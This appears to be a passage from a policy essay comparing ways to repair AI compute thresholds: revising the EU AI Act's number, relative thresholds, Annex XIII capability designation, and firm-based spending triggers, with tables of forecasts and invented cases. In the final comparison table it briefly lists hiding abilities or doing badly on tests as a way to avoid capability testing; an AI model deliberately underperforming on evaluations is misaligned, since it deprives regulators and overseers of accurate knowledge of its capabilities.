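The simplest way to fix an AI threshold is to change the number. As algorithms and hardware improve, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

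California's officials have less power. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027.

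It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Improving algorithms are a reason to lower it, but a regulator with a small staff may want to raise it as more models exceed it. The table shows how many models different thresholds might cover, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | Source of forecast | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Kumar and Manning | 165 in total by the end of 2028 (103 to 306) |
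| 10²⁶ FLOP | Kumar and Manning | 81 in total by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI | About 10 in total by 2026, more than 200 by 2030 |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | Kumar and Manning | 14 to 16 new ones each year from 2025 to 2028 |

Epoch's projection is roughly consistent with the 2028 forecasts given earlier, which came from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning. If Epoch's count grew at a steady percentage rate from 10 in 2026 to 200 in 2030, it would be about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch's figure may be lower because it counts only notable models.

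Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would halve the number of models it covers by the end of 2028. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so that would mean two models per person instead of four. The reduction would not last, because Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models crossing each fixed threshold to rise every year. At the fivefold yearly growth reported earlier, the compute used for the largest training runs rises tenfold in around 17 months.

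A higher threshold would also miss some very capable models, probably including GPT-5. If the EU had already raised its threshold when GPT-5 came out, the Commission would have had to designate it individually. The EU would then rely more on individual designation, which is slower and less predictable than a threshold.

A **relative threshold** would adjust automatically. Suppose a rule covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, and a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ is covered. If another developer then completes a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ and the 6 × 10²⁵ model is no longer covered, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

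Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models a relative threshold covers each year will stay almost flat, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. The number itself is less certain than the trend, since Epoch found a historical median of only three such models a year. A relative threshold makes planning harder for developers, however, because they would need to know how much compute their rivals had used, and many companies keep that secret. A regulator could deal with this by publishing a fixed figure once a year.

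Whether a relative threshold makes sense depends on the harm. It suits the EU's standard of high-impact capabilities, which is itself relative. It doesn't suit California's aim of preventing catastrophic incidents, because the threshold would rise with the largest training run while algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

Avoidance would probably continue around any new number, as it did when France lowered its threshold for hiring an architect.

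### Testing what a model can do

The Commission's power to designate models is the EU's version of New York's list. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used in training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy;
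- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why a regulator might want such a list. It is below the compute threshold, but its parameter count, training data and reported benchmark results all point towards designation. Officials cannot use the list to designate a model that works only with proteins, because such a model is not general-purpose.

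Developers will find Annex XIII harder to apply than New York's list. One feature was enough to decide a bookshop's status, and the owner could check for it. The Annex does not say how much weight each criterion has, so a company with strong benchmark results but few users can only guess at the outcome. The Commission could make its decisions more predictable by publishing its reasons, but the first few companies would have no precedents. A company could also challenge its designation in the EU's courts, though its challenge would probably be narrower than the New York case because the Act expressly says the compute figure is not the only test.

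Some of the criteria are also poor measures of danger. Counting users makes sense because a popular model can spread a harm widely, but an attacker needs only one copy of a dangerous model. Parameter count and data size mostly repeat information already in the compute figure. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are closest to the harm, and can detect capability that comes from distillation, fine-tuning or better algorithms. But officials can run them only once a model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

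Governor Newsom gave reasons for looking beyond size when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

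The complaint about ignoring use is weaker than it sounds. SB 1047 was mainly about catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A model that could help cause those would be dangerous even if its developer sold it for tutoring. A regulator also cannot know all of a model's uses before training, when many of the bill's duties began.

Newsom's point about small models was stronger. But if regulators stop using size, they need another way to choose which models to test. Suppose a serious evaluation costs $100,000, an invented figure. Testing the million or so models that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024 would cost $100 billion. Testing the 327 models that Epoch thought had used, or might have used, at least 10²³ FLOP would cost about $33 million. A compute threshold therefore makes testing affordable, and regulators could set it much lower for tests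 than for heavier duties. They would still miss a dangerous model below 10²³ FLOP unless a researcher, customer or whistleblower reported it.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. He may therefore have objected less to the threshold than to the duties SB 1047 placed on companies above it.

### Covering the firm

American state laws combine the compute threshold with a test of company size. In California, a developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations has the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois also have revenue conditions. These conditions only reduce burdens, so they don't bring in a large company whose models are all below the compute threshold.

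A true **firm-based trigger** would do that. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that regulators should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, and suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Bank regulation already works partly this way, since the Federal Reserve supervises large banks as whole firms.

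This approach is less affected by the developments that weaken compute thresholds, because a company that replaces a large training run with heavy inference, or distils one model from another, still spends a lot on AI. Duties on the company could also clearly apply before a model's release. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed the lack of such clear pre-release duties in the AI Act.

The table tests several rules against invented companies. The last column assumes a trigger of $1 billion a year in AI spending.

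| Company and model | 10²⁶ threshold alone | EU threshold and designation | California's heavier duties | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, dangerous model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large laboratory, dangerous model at 5 × 10²⁵ | **Missed** | Covered | **Missed** | Covered |
| Small firm, dangerous model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | **Missed** | **Missed** |
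| Small firm, dangerous model at 5 × 10²⁴ | **Missed** | Depends on the Commission | **Missed** | **Missed** |
| Bank with a large AI budget and harmless models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | **Wrongly caught** |

A small firm could plausibly train a model at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the computing would cost about $140 million, which investors could provide before the firm had earned anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Spending is therefore a better measure than revenue of what a firm can build, especially when the revenue is from the previous year and the firm is growing fast.

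Neither measure helps with the small firm at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *California Report* is sceptical of thresholds based only on a developer's general characteristics, and this gap is a good reason to be. If a handful of people can make a dangerous model by fine-tuning one they downloaded, a rule for large companies will not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes most sense if the worst dangers come from organisations with a great deal of money and computing power.

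Large companies could try to avoid a firm-based trigger by splitting up. Suppose a company with $900 million in revenue moves its AI work into a new subsidiary with no revenue. This does not work in California, because the law adds the revenue of affiliates, defined as companies that control one another or are under common control. The company would have to give up control of the subsidiary, perhaps by keeping only a minority stake in it and buying its output under a long contract. Officials would then have to study that contract, as a town would if Wal-Mart had leased its garden centre to someone else.

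Affiliates might be more useful for avoiding the compute test, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but does not clearly do the same for their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, but neither subsidiary would be a frontier developer if the law counts only a developer's own compute. A court might well reject such an obvious manoeuvre, although the judges in Les Hommes did not reject the one before them.

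### Choosing between the repairs

Each repair saves the regulator trouble in one place and creates it in another.

| | New number | Test of substance | Firm-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the regulator | Low, but it has to keep revising the number | High for each model | Low to identify firms, higher to supervise them |
| Certainty for developers | High until the next revision | Low at first | High, except near the line or when control is unclear |
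| Typical error | Misses efficient models | Misses models nobody thinks to test | Misses small firms, catches harmless large ones |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Stay just below the number | Hide abilities or do badly on tests | Give up formal control of a laboratory |

Legislators can combine these repairs, and the result depends on whether they join the conditions with "and" or "or". California uses "and" for its heavier duties, which apply only to a developer with a large model and high revenue. This spares small companies, but it also exempts a dangerous model if either the model's size or the developer's revenue is below the threshold. The EU uses "or", so a model can come under the rules through either its compute or designation. New York's bookshop rule also used "or", so a single booth could bring a shop under the rule even if it was full of ordinary books.

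A rule that uses "or" misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, so it is easier to justify when the first duty is light. Legislators could require a short notification from any developer above either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, then use capability tests to decide who gets the heavier duties. Officials would then learn about a large laboratory's efficient model and a well-funded start-up with no revenue. The bank would also have to submit a notification. The small firm with a model at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still not be covered unless the compute threshold for notification was well below today's, or officials could act on a tip as the Commission can.
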